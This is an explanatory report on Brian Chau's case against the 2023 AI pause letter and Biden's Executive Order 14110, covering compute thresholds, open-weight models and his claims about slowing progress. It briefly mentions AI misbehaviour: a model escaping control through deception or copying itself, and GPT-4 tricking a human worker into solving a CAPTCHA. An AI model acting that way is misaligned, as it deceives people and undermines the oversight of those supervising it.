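# Brian Chau's case against the 2023 AI pause letter and Biden's AI executive order

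## Who is Brian Chau, and what did the pause letter and the executive order ask for?

Brian Chau is a Canadian writer and former software engineer. He publishes the newsletter From the New World and was the first executive director of Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that opposes most proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. This report covers his case against two documents from 2023. In the "pause letter" of March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), which President Biden signed on 30 October, set federal policy on AI.

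Chau attacked the order by name in two op-eds and an interview. He devoted no essay to the letter, so readers have to infer his objection to it from his general argument against slowing AI research. He did not tailor that argument to the letter, and it applies to some parts of the letter better than to others.

### Chau and Alliance for the Future

Chau came to AI policy from mathematics and programming. He shares the record for youngest Canadian gold medalist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, according to the episode notes for The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 200 Brian Chau on AI Pluralism* (2023). He also has a degree from the University of Waterloo, according to Razib Khan's podcast Unsupervised Learning (2025). In September 2023 he still wrote software for a living and posted in his spare time, mostly about American bureaucracy and political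 theory. He also had a podcast, on which he had interviewed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and a second newsletter, AI Pluralism. The title referred to his idea that language models would give outsiders the polished prose that had set established newspapers apart, and so widen the range of political views that get a hearing.

Chau began working in AI policy because of the order. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Jim Rutt, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283*, that people around him had seen the order as a direct threat, above all to open-source AI. They all agreed that somebody should respond, but they were too busy, so Chau volunteered, moved to Washington and co-founded Alliance for the Future. He gave this account after the order was repealed, but the group's early writing supports it. In its manifesto, which Chau published in his newsletter, the group warned that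 restrictions on "dual-use" models, a term used in the order, would lead to American deaths.

Alliance for the Future describes itself on its *About Us* page as a coalition formed "to oppose the escalating panic around AI". Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chairs the board. Its other members include Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the AI hardware company Extropic. Verdon also founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants faster technological progress and treats most attempts to restrain it as harmful. The Alliance's manifesto is more moderate than Verdon's involvement might suggest. The Alliance accepts that fraud, identity theft and child pornography should be crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. It objects to rules on the technology itself, which it compares to punishing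 every C++ programmer because some write malware.

"Regulatory capture", a term from the manifesto, recurs throughout Chau's work. It ordinarily means that a private group steers a regulator or a rule for its own ends. In the textbook case, an established firm lobbies for an expensive license because it can afford one and its smaller rivals cannot. The Alliance uses the term for "new agencies, organizations, and licensing schemes to lock out competitors", which comes close to treating a new agency as evidence of capture. Chau later applied the idea to a group trying to advance a belief rather than protect a market.

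The other term, "open source", here describes a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical values set during training on which the model's behavior depends. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and build it into a product. "Open-weight" is more exact, because a company can release the weights and keep its training data private, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. The Alliance's argument for openness starts with cost. Training a large model can take tens of millions of dollars in hardware, while adapting a published one is far cheaper. On this view, a rule that discouraged publication would most hurt people with no large company behind them.

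Chau no longer runs the Alliance for the Future. Khan's podcast notes of 29 January 2025 still call him executive director, but the Alliance's undated page lists him among its alumni, so he presumably left after that date. *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, documented his offensive public statements about Black people, women and transgender people, and reported that he did not respond to a request for comment. Transformer also said that several of the Alliance's claims about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, were false, including the claim that the bill would create an unaccountable division with police powers.

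### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dates its letter to 22 March 2023, and it was public by 29 March, when Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, reposted the full text on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism, which becomes important in Chau's later writing, is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Some of its donors fund work on AI risk.) The letter's central request was that all AI labs immediately stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

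Before the public uses a model, its developer trains it by running enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights to improve the outputs. The pause request covered only training, and only at the largest scale. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, dated 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute denied that it wanted a ban on AI research in general or on products already for sale. It said that only a very small pool of developers could train models at that scale.

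Nobody can measure the power of a model that does not yet exist, so the institute looked instead at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and according to the institute, most researchers considered it a good proxy for how powerful the model would be. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a duty takes effect. The institute did not specify a threshold, but Biden's officials later did, and much of Chau's objection to the order concerns the consequences of regulating by such a number.

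The signatories wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They raised questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of satisfying jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization, and argued that unelected technology executives should not settle these questions alone. They also cited OpenAI's statement that independent review might at some point be important before the training of future systems, and said that point had come.

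During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, an auditing and certification system, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to handle economic and political disruption. This list matters to Chau's case at least as much as the six months do, because a regulatory authority with auditors and certificates is permanent, unlike a pause, and is the sort of body that the Alliance set out to prevent. The institute conceded that the wider program would take longer than six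 months.

The institute answered two objections that were already circulating and that Chau's readers would recognize. It said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It responded to the charge that nobody had done such a thing before by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for safe research, after which biotechnology advanced rapidly. Chau prefers the precedent of nuclear power, which leads to the opposite conclusion.

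The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. A year later, Aguirre (2024) put the total above 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. The early list was unreliable because the text leaked before its release date and people maliciously added false names. The institute then tightened its checks. It also acknowledged that some real signatories disagreed with parts of the text.

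No major lab paused, as You On AI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* notes. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, before the letter came out, according to press coverage that a commenter quoted under Stein-Perlman's post. Because nobody tried the pause, the episode did not directly test the institute's hopes for it or Chau's predictions of harm from slowing AI.

### The order

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It must rest on powers the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's was unusually long, at almost 20,000 words according to Northeastern University's *Are we focusing too much on the risks of AI*, or 63 pages by Chau's count.

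The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists eight principles before its instructions. They cover the safety and security of AI; innovation and competition; support for workers; equity and civil rights; consumer protection; privacy and civil liberties; the government's own use of AI; and American leadership abroad. This breadth partly explains the variety of Chau's complaints. He objected to the safety provisions, the equity provisions, and Biden's decision to put both in one document. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises* traces parts of the order to earlier federal guidance, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

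In much of the executive order, Biden told named officials to produce something by a deadline. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for developing and deploying safe AI and procedures for "red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The Secretary of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other officials had to study the effects on employment. Biden's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies.

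Some provisions went beyond internal government paperwork. The order created a category, the "dual-use foundation model," for large models that are trained on broad data, are useful in many contexts, and either perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. Frontier AI companies also had to report to the government, under rules that relied on compute thresholds.

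Biden's executive order was modest compared with the pause letter. Like the letter, it addressed testing, labels for synthetic content and oversight of the largest models, but it did not order anyone to stop training or create a licensing authority. Chau described the order similarly in his second op-ed on the subject, *Trump's AI vision* in The Blaze, writing that it set goals and deadlines for agencies "to produce reports and issue internally binding guidance". He worried about what the agencies would do next. He argued that guidance and committees could outlast the order, and that a new president would have to dismantle them one by one.

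President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Days later, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real*, he told federal officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. Chau noted in his February interview that Trump had also singled out two White House budget office memoranda on AI for review, the kind of follow-up Chau had called for. Trump signed another AI order on 2 June 2026. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause that bars reading the new order as authority for mandatory licensing of AI models.

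### The texts that carry Chau's case

The essay closest in subject to the pause letter is From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*. In it, Chau condemns "a dangerous fringe" that advocates slowing or stopping AI research, and predicts that such a policy would cause a great many deaths. He names no document, but his description plainly covers people who wanted a pause. The letter's signatories had asked for something narrower than a halt to research. One reader objected in the comments that the supposed fringe included pioneers of the field, and some pioneers had indeed signed the letter.

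Chau's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* is probably the closest in time to the letter, since he calls GPT-4 OpenAI's latest release. He also posted the first part on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoping to persuade readers that they overestimated the speed of future progress. He does not mention the letter there, but he warns against overregulation, "particularly restriction on access rather than development". That emphasis makes the essay awkward to use against the letter, because the signatories wanted to restrict development and leave access alone.

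Between the pause letter and the executive order, Chau spoke briefly about regulation at the end of the September 2023 interview in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 200*. He said that most people who want to regulate AI want censorship, and that a thoughtful minority gets more attention than its influence in Washington justifies. By his first op-ed on the order, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), he had come to see effective altruists as a power inside the government, holding together a coalition that wanted to control AI.

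| Text | Date | Target |
|---|---|---|
| *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, by Chau | Undated; after GPT-4's release in March 2023 | AI progress, with a warning on regulation in general |
| Interview, The Jim Rutt Show | 28 September 2023 | Regulation in general |
| Manifesto, Alliance for the Future | Undated; probably early 2024 | Regulation in general, with a passage on the order |
| Op-ed, The Federalist | 23 April 2024 | The order |
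| *The Enemies of Progress*, From the New World | Undated | Slowing or stopping AI research |
| Op-ed, The Blaze | Between Trump's election in November 2024 and the repeal | The order and how to undo it |
| Interview, The Jim Rutt Show | 11 February 2025 | The order, after its repeal |

Chau's other AI commentary from early 2025 is mostly about DeepSeek, whose open-weight models had come close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. He wrote a newsletter post about two of these models, and Khan linked to it in the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau*. He also discussed them with the writer Richard Hanania in Hanania's livestream *DeepSeek*. No statement by Chau on AI from 2026 has been found.

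## Why did Chau think that slowing AI would do harm?

In one essay, Chau argued that machine learning was running out of easy gains, so heavy regulation might stop its progress altogether. In another, he argued that other technologies had stagnated under regulation and that many people had died as a result. Neither essay mentions the pause letter, so readers have to infer his case against it.

### Diminishing returns

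In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, Chau tried to correct what he saw as Silicon Valley's habit of assuming that technical trends continue indefinitely. He argued that the methods behind recent progress follow an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. He thought most of them had already stagnated or probably would within ten years.

Chau considers parallelization, or doing many calculations at the same time, the most important mechanism behind AI's progress. A neural network is largely a set of grids of numbers, which a computer must repeatedly multiply and add to run the network. Many of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a suitable machine can do them at once. Ordinary processors are bad at this, but graphics chips are much better, and researchers who adopted them got a severalfold increase in speed. Google later built chips solely for machine learning.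 Chau is irritated by people who cite Moore's law to explain this progress, because that law concerns how densely manufacturers can pack transistors, and he attributes most of the improvement to the way specialized chips organize the work.

Engineers also made the code more efficient. People write programs in languages they can read, and other programs translate these into instructions for the chip, often very inefficiently. For the operations that neural networks use most, engineers wrote efficient instructions, called kernels, by hand. Chau compares the old arrangement to a nuclear plant that powers an enormous flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight saves a great deal of energy, but only once. He also describes a "kernel curse". Unfamiliar designs start out slow because they lack fast kernels, so researchers prefer operations that already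 have them, and the field drifts toward small variations on existing designs.

The remaining option was to buy more chips. Chau wrote that the top laboratories had so far been short of talent rather than money, but that this was about to change. He quoted an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every input. A model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about three months. A model with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion and occupy a million chips for over two years.

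So a model ten times larger costs a hundred times more. Chau does not explain the jump, but it follows from a standard approximation, in which training compute is about six times the number of parameters (*N*) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data (*D*). A bigger model needs proportionally more data to make good use of its size, so both numbers grow tenfold:

6 × 10*N* × 10*D* = 100 × 6*ND*

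The chip figures are roughly consistent. The smaller run takes 300,000 chip-months, and a hundred times that is 30 million chip-months, which a million chips would take two and a half years to supply.

Chau concluded that AI progress in general was slowing or close to slowing, and that economic forecasters should assume capabilities fairly close to what AI had then. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at under 5%. The essay quotes Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which defines AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

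These conclusions go well beyond the evidence in the essay. Chau's forecast covered the whole field, but he had argued the case only for hardware and low-level code. He admitted that his hardware data came from studies with different methods, and he did not expect anyone to draw a definite conclusion from them. He planned two more parts, on algorithms and on data, but neither is known to have appeared. Their absence matters because he conceded that better model designs could make training more efficient and push back the cost barrier. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that none of the relevant factors seemed to be hitting a strong barrier, and that AI programming assistants might soon speed up work on kernels and algorithms.

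### Nuclear power as a warning

Chau ended the technical essay by warning that AI progress is "neither inevitable nor infinite". *The Enemies of Progress*, in From the New World, is about the claim that progress is not inevitable. Chau recounts a founder's complaint that belief in inevitable AGI had led researchers to abandon the fundamental work it would require. According to the founder, some were rushing to make money while they could, and a fringe wanted to slow or stop research. Chau's own complaint is that people who think progress will simply happen do not bother to defend it politically, and they lose to people who organize against it.

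He says this has already happened in nuclear power, drug discovery and high-speed transport, where rules restricted both what inventors needed, such as energy and talent, and what they could sell. He believes that rules would also have held back mRNA vaccines without Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines to the public, and that hundreds of thousands more people would have died. He infers from these cases that slowing AI research would kill "hundreds of thousands, if not millions of Americans".

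Chau offers no calculation for that number. He relies on the idea of an "invisible graveyard", the people who die because a treatment reached them too late or never. According to the show notes for a podcast by Hanania (2024), *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, he expected AI to do particular good in biotechnology and software development, so he had a reason to connect AI with medicine. A lasting halt to AI research could plausibly lead to deaths in this way. To make the same case against a six-month pause, Chau would have to show which treatments would arrive later because a laboratory had postponed its next large training run, and he does not try.

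Chau's main example is nuclear power. He writes that activists used fears of outdated reactors to win the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the commission "unilaterally banned new nuclear power plants for 50 years". Elsewhere in the essay he calls this a de facto ban, which is easier to defend.

There was no ban in the literal sense. Utilities finished dozens of reactors under the commission's licenses in the 1970s and 1980s, and nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of American electricity since then. What dried up was new construction. Work on the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina began in 1978. No utility then started a reactor that it went on to complete until 2013, when work began on Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission had licensed that unit and its twin the year before, and Unit 3 entered service in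 2023. (Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee opened in 2016, but its builders had started in 1973.)

A gap of 35 years is still striking, especially since the government had forecast in 1973 that nuclear power would supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000. The commission's growing list of requirements made reactors more expensive, and Chau is right that a regulator can stop an industry without banning it. But he blames the regulator for the whole gap, even though electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to build, and in the 2010s the commission licensed several reactors that nobody finished.

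The nuclear story works much better as a warning about the pause letter's long-term program of regulation and safety proofs than about the six-month pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter, but in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) he wrote that his biggest worry was the burden of proof it placed on new systems. He thought this was "not so far from a de facto ban" and compared it to the habits of nuclear and drug regulators. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen, a prominent opponent of the letter, treated any temporary pause as equivalent to a permanent one. That assumption would extend the nuclear comparison to the six-month pause, but Chau does not make it in either essay.

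### Can both arguments be right?

If bigger models bring ever smaller gains, dangerous systems are far away and a pause adds little safety. Mowshowitz accepted this logic, writing that anyone who thinks AGI is almost certainly distant probably should not support the letter. But the same premise implies that a pause does little harm, because six months without a larger model is a small loss if that model was going to be only slightly better. Chau's death toll depends on AI research being valuable enough that delay kills people, yet in his technical essay he tells forecasters to expect little improvement.

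He could answer that most of the benefit will come from models that already exist. In the technical essay he says that widespread use of current models, "with zero further improvement", would be an economic revolution. This also explains why he feared limits on access more than limits on development, since if capabilities are near a plateau, who may use them matters more. The position is consistent, but it doesn't count against the pause letter, whose signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" of enjoying existing systems.

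Chau's views are easier to reconcile if he thinks progress is fragile. When the easy gains are gone, a field depends on new ideas, which take money, talent and freedom to experiment. A rule that would barely affect a booming industry could then stop progress, which is presumably why he warned that overregulation might end AI progress "altogether". This is a reasonable argument against a permanent licensing body, but a weaker one against a pause on the largest training runs. The signatories wanted researchers to use the pause to make existing systems more accurate, robust and interpretable, which is closer to the fundamental research Chau thought was lacking than more scaling would have been.

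### How the letter's authors answered such objections

The Future of Life Institute expected some readers to dismiss AGI as hype. Its staff conceded that they might be wrong about AGI, but replied that AI systems were becoming more powerful whatever they were called, and that nobody knew the upper limit. They also gave examples of harm that did not depend on AGI. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. These examples show that there is reason to worry even if AGI is far off, but they are poor evidence for this particular pause, which would have left both models in use.

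Stuart Russell, who had advised on the letter's text, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread it as a ban on AI research. Mowshowitz argued that during a pause, OpenAI and Google could have kept gathering data, refining their existing models and building products on them. A GPT-5 trained six months late would have included almost six months of extra progress, so he expected very little effect on the overall pace. If he was right, Chau's warning about deadly stagnation applies only to whatever rules came after the pause.

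The weaker part of the institute's case was its claim that a pause was feasible. Its staff believed that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. The laboratories made no such commitment. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom", and said he had never expected the letter to stop them. Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had by then "only accelerated" their adoption of AI.

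Mowshowitz valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent for later cooperation. Someone who shares Chau's view of nuclear regulation would find that reason more alarming than the six-month delay itself.

### Did progress slow down?

One of the two predictions in Chau's essay, that AI progress was slowing or soon would, has turned out to be wrong.

The advice to assume that capabilities would stay close to GPT-4's has turned out to be especially poor. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen well above GPT-4's. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching gold-medal standard in a contest for school students that requires full written proofs.

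The cost barrier failed to hold because algorithms improved, a factor Chau had mentioned but left for a planned second part. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that each year developers can reach the same performance with a sixth of the compute. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a hundredfold increase in cost, from $300 million to $30 billion, in a little over two and a half years. The estimate is an average and will not hold for every kind of task, but Chau's original argument would survive only if the estimate were far too high.

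Chau was right on a narrower point, that scaling brings diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes the gains from scaling as very impressive but the returns to compute as logarithmic, so each further step of improvement requires multiplying the compute again. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show this pattern on a mathematics exam, both for compute used in training and for compute used while the model works on an answer. Diminishing returns slow progress only if developers stop multiplying their compute and stop finding better ways to use it, and developers did neither. In January 2025, according to the notes for Unsupervised Learning, Chau was still arguing that scaling had begun to hit diminishing returns and that AI would not keep gaining power just because developers put more resources into the same problems. That claim is more defensible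 than the essay's because it leaves room for progress from new methods.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin reviewed the evidence for an acceleration in 2026 and found it less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. But he was questioning how much AI had sped up, which is very different from what Chau predicted. Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that it was rapidly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, after an AI company proved a conjecture in quantum physics.

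Chau has since used improved AI himself. He founded Effort News, an investigative outlet, and in an undated episode of the podcast Infinite Loops, *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism*, he described having AI search every row of a federal table of health grants for newsworthy changes, which he said would take a lifetime by hand. But he called the articles AI writes "utterly terrible".

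The 2043 forecast cannot be settled yet. AGI may not arrive by then, and even an earlier arrival would not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a probability just under 5% sometimes happen. But Chau derived the figure from an expected slowdown, and without that slowdown, little in the essay supports so low a number. Defending it today would require a different argument, for example that the remaining human tasks are much harder to automate than the ones AI has mastered.

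### The 2026 letter from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter that started from the opposite expectation. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had signed the letter, later reported about 1,337.

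The employees wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to use that option. That admission is a problem for the 2023 letter's call for an immediate, verifiable pause.

The letter counts more strongly against Chau's description of people who want to slow AI as a "dangerous fringe". Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories were still a minority of the staff, at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind, according to an early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn. Most employees may have disagreed, or just not bothered to sign. But Chau also complained, according to the notes for Hanania's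 podcast, that many people who write about AI risk know little about the underlying technology, and that is hard to say of these signatories.

At least one signatory shared Chau's fear that a slowdown would become permanent. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy supported coordinating the pace of AI development but opposed stopping it, and promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The letter did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how it would end. Those details would determine whether the nuclear comparison applies.

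## Did the order's compute threshold and reporting rules threaten small and open-source developers?

Almost no small developer could have reached the order's main compute threshold in 2023, and the order did not forbid anyone to publish a model. Critics had better reason to worry about the much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and about the Commerce Department's power to change the thresholds later.

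### What developers had to report

In section 4.2 of the order, the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense and collect information from it. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to do so.

A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it secured them, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, Biden asked for the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's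 ability to copy itself. The section did not require a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to report, and to update the criteria regularly. Until then, default thresholds applied:

| What a developer or owner had | Default threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
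| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with networking above 100 gigabits a second | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second |

The cluster rule covered individuals as well as companies, but it applied only to enormous clusters. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format then usual for training. A cluster at the threshold would have needed about 100,000 of them. At full theoretical speed, it would have performed 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed, so a month is more realistic.

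### How far below the threshold was Llama 2?

Meta's Llama 2, the model that the Alliance's manifesto uses to illustrate the cost of training, is a good test. Meta published the weights in July 2023. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

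Meta used about 1/120 of the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train Llama 2. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Probably no general model at the time exceeded it.

Most small developers fine-tune a published model, training it a little further on their own data, rather than train a large model from scratch. A start-up that fine-tuned Llama 2 on a billion tokens would use about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold.

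The cost of training also kept small firms below the threshold. If an H100 runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, a low price in 2023, that comes to $140 million before salaries. The cost of writing a report is trivial for a company with that budget.

Biden's order was ambiguous on one point because it did not define "developing" a model. If a large company published a model above the threshold and a start-up fine-tuned it, the start-up would do very little computing itself, but its modified model would have more than 10²⁶ operations behind it. It was unclear whether the start-up would have to report. The question stayed hypothetical while the order was in force, at least for the best-known open-weight models. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the biggest open-weight models of 2024, took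 only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

### The lower threshold for biology

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and small organizations did exceed it. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, released the weights of its DNA model Evo 2, which had taken about twice as much compute as ESM3. Arc avoided the question of whether it had to report the model only because Trump had revoked the order a month earlier.

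Chau says he wants to protect developers like these, but he does not seem to have raised the point. The order still required only a report, and Biden had a reason for the lower threshold, since a model trained on biological sequences may be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

### What Chau's group argued

No comment by Chau on the thresholds or the reporting duties has been found. He described a fear for open-source AI to Rutt, but the reasons behind it have to be taken from the manifesto.

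The Alliance for the Future argues that AI is "a process, not an object", a category that includes both billion-dollar models and methods one engineer could write in a night. Nearly every company will eventually use some of them, it argues, so an AI regulator would end up supervising everybody's software. This is a good argument against licensing AI in general, but it has little force against section 4.2. A training run of 10²⁶ operations involves tens of thousands of chips and a very large electricity bill, so a compute threshold lets a regulator find those runs and ignore small projects.

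The manifesto's legal principle is that the state should punish harmful acts and leave the tools alone. This works when the harm is limited and the police can find a culprit who fears punishment, but it works badly for some of the dangers in Biden's definition. Prosecution after a biological attack cannot undo the deaths, and if a model deceives the people supervising it, there may be no human culprit. American law already controls explosives and dangerous pathogens in advance because punishment would come too late for the victims. Reporting is also much milder than the "collective punishment" that the Alliance warns about.

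The Alliance also argues that limits on "dual-use" models would weaken the military as well as the economy. It points out that the transmitter in a phone is little different from the one in a remote-controlled bomb, and claims that America won the Second World War and the Cold War by accelerating such technologies. But Biden's order used the term much more narrowly than the manifesto, which would count a phone as dual-use. The order's term covered only potentially dangerous models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Reporting to the Commerce Department also doesn't restrict anything by itself.

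The national security argument would matter more if reports led to restrictions, and the order's text gives some support to Chau's warning in The Blaze about what agencies would do after they finished their reports. In section 4.4, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The word "publication" matters for open-weight models because their developers publish the weights. In section 4.3, Biden told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory.

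### Open models and section 4.6

The manifesto's case for open source relates more closely to the order. The Alliance argues that openness saves money for people who adapt a published model and keeps the industry from paying for the same training twice. It says openness also lets talented engineers without private wealth or institutional backing take part, and exposes the software to public scrutiny, so that people can find and fix security flaws. The Alliance also wants the government to fund open-source organizations.

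The economic argument holds up well. In the Llama 2 example, fine-tuning on a billion tokens took 1/2,000 of the compute Meta spent on the original training. The security argument is weaker because the analogy with ordinary open-source software is imperfect. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read 70 billion parameters that way. Outsiders can still learn a great deal about an open model, including its safety, by probing it. But if they find a dangerous flaw, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

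In section 4.6 of the order, Biden acknowledged that widely available weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but could also let users remove a model's safeguards. He did not restrict the release of such weights. He gave the head of the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of open weights and their benefits, including for safety research.

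Section 4.2 was a slightly awkward fit for open developers because it required companies to explain how they protected their model weights from theft, even if they planned to release those weights publicly. But a company could have reported that it planned to publish its weights, and the section didn't prohibit publication.

In a July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the ability to act if the evidence changed. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. The result was good for Chau's side, and it came from the process Biden had set up, while the order was still in force. It was also provisional, and a later administration could have read the same report as a plan for deciding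 when to impose limits.

### Could officials lower the threshold?

Critics of compute thresholds reply that today's exemption may not last. Officials can lower the threshold, and even if they don't, more developers reach it as computing gets cheaper.

The Secretary of Commerce could have lowered the compute threshold to cover smaller models. Biden's order let the Secretary redefine the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis" and set no minimum for the threshold. The main limit was the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required tens of billions of parameters. Llama 2, with 70 billion, would have met that requirement. To cover a model of that size, the Secretary would still have had to argue that it was dangerous, but would not have needed a new law or executive order.

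In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required quarterly reports. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. It also proposed raising the minimum networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have slightly narrowed the rule. The department had not finalized the regulation when Trump revoked the order.

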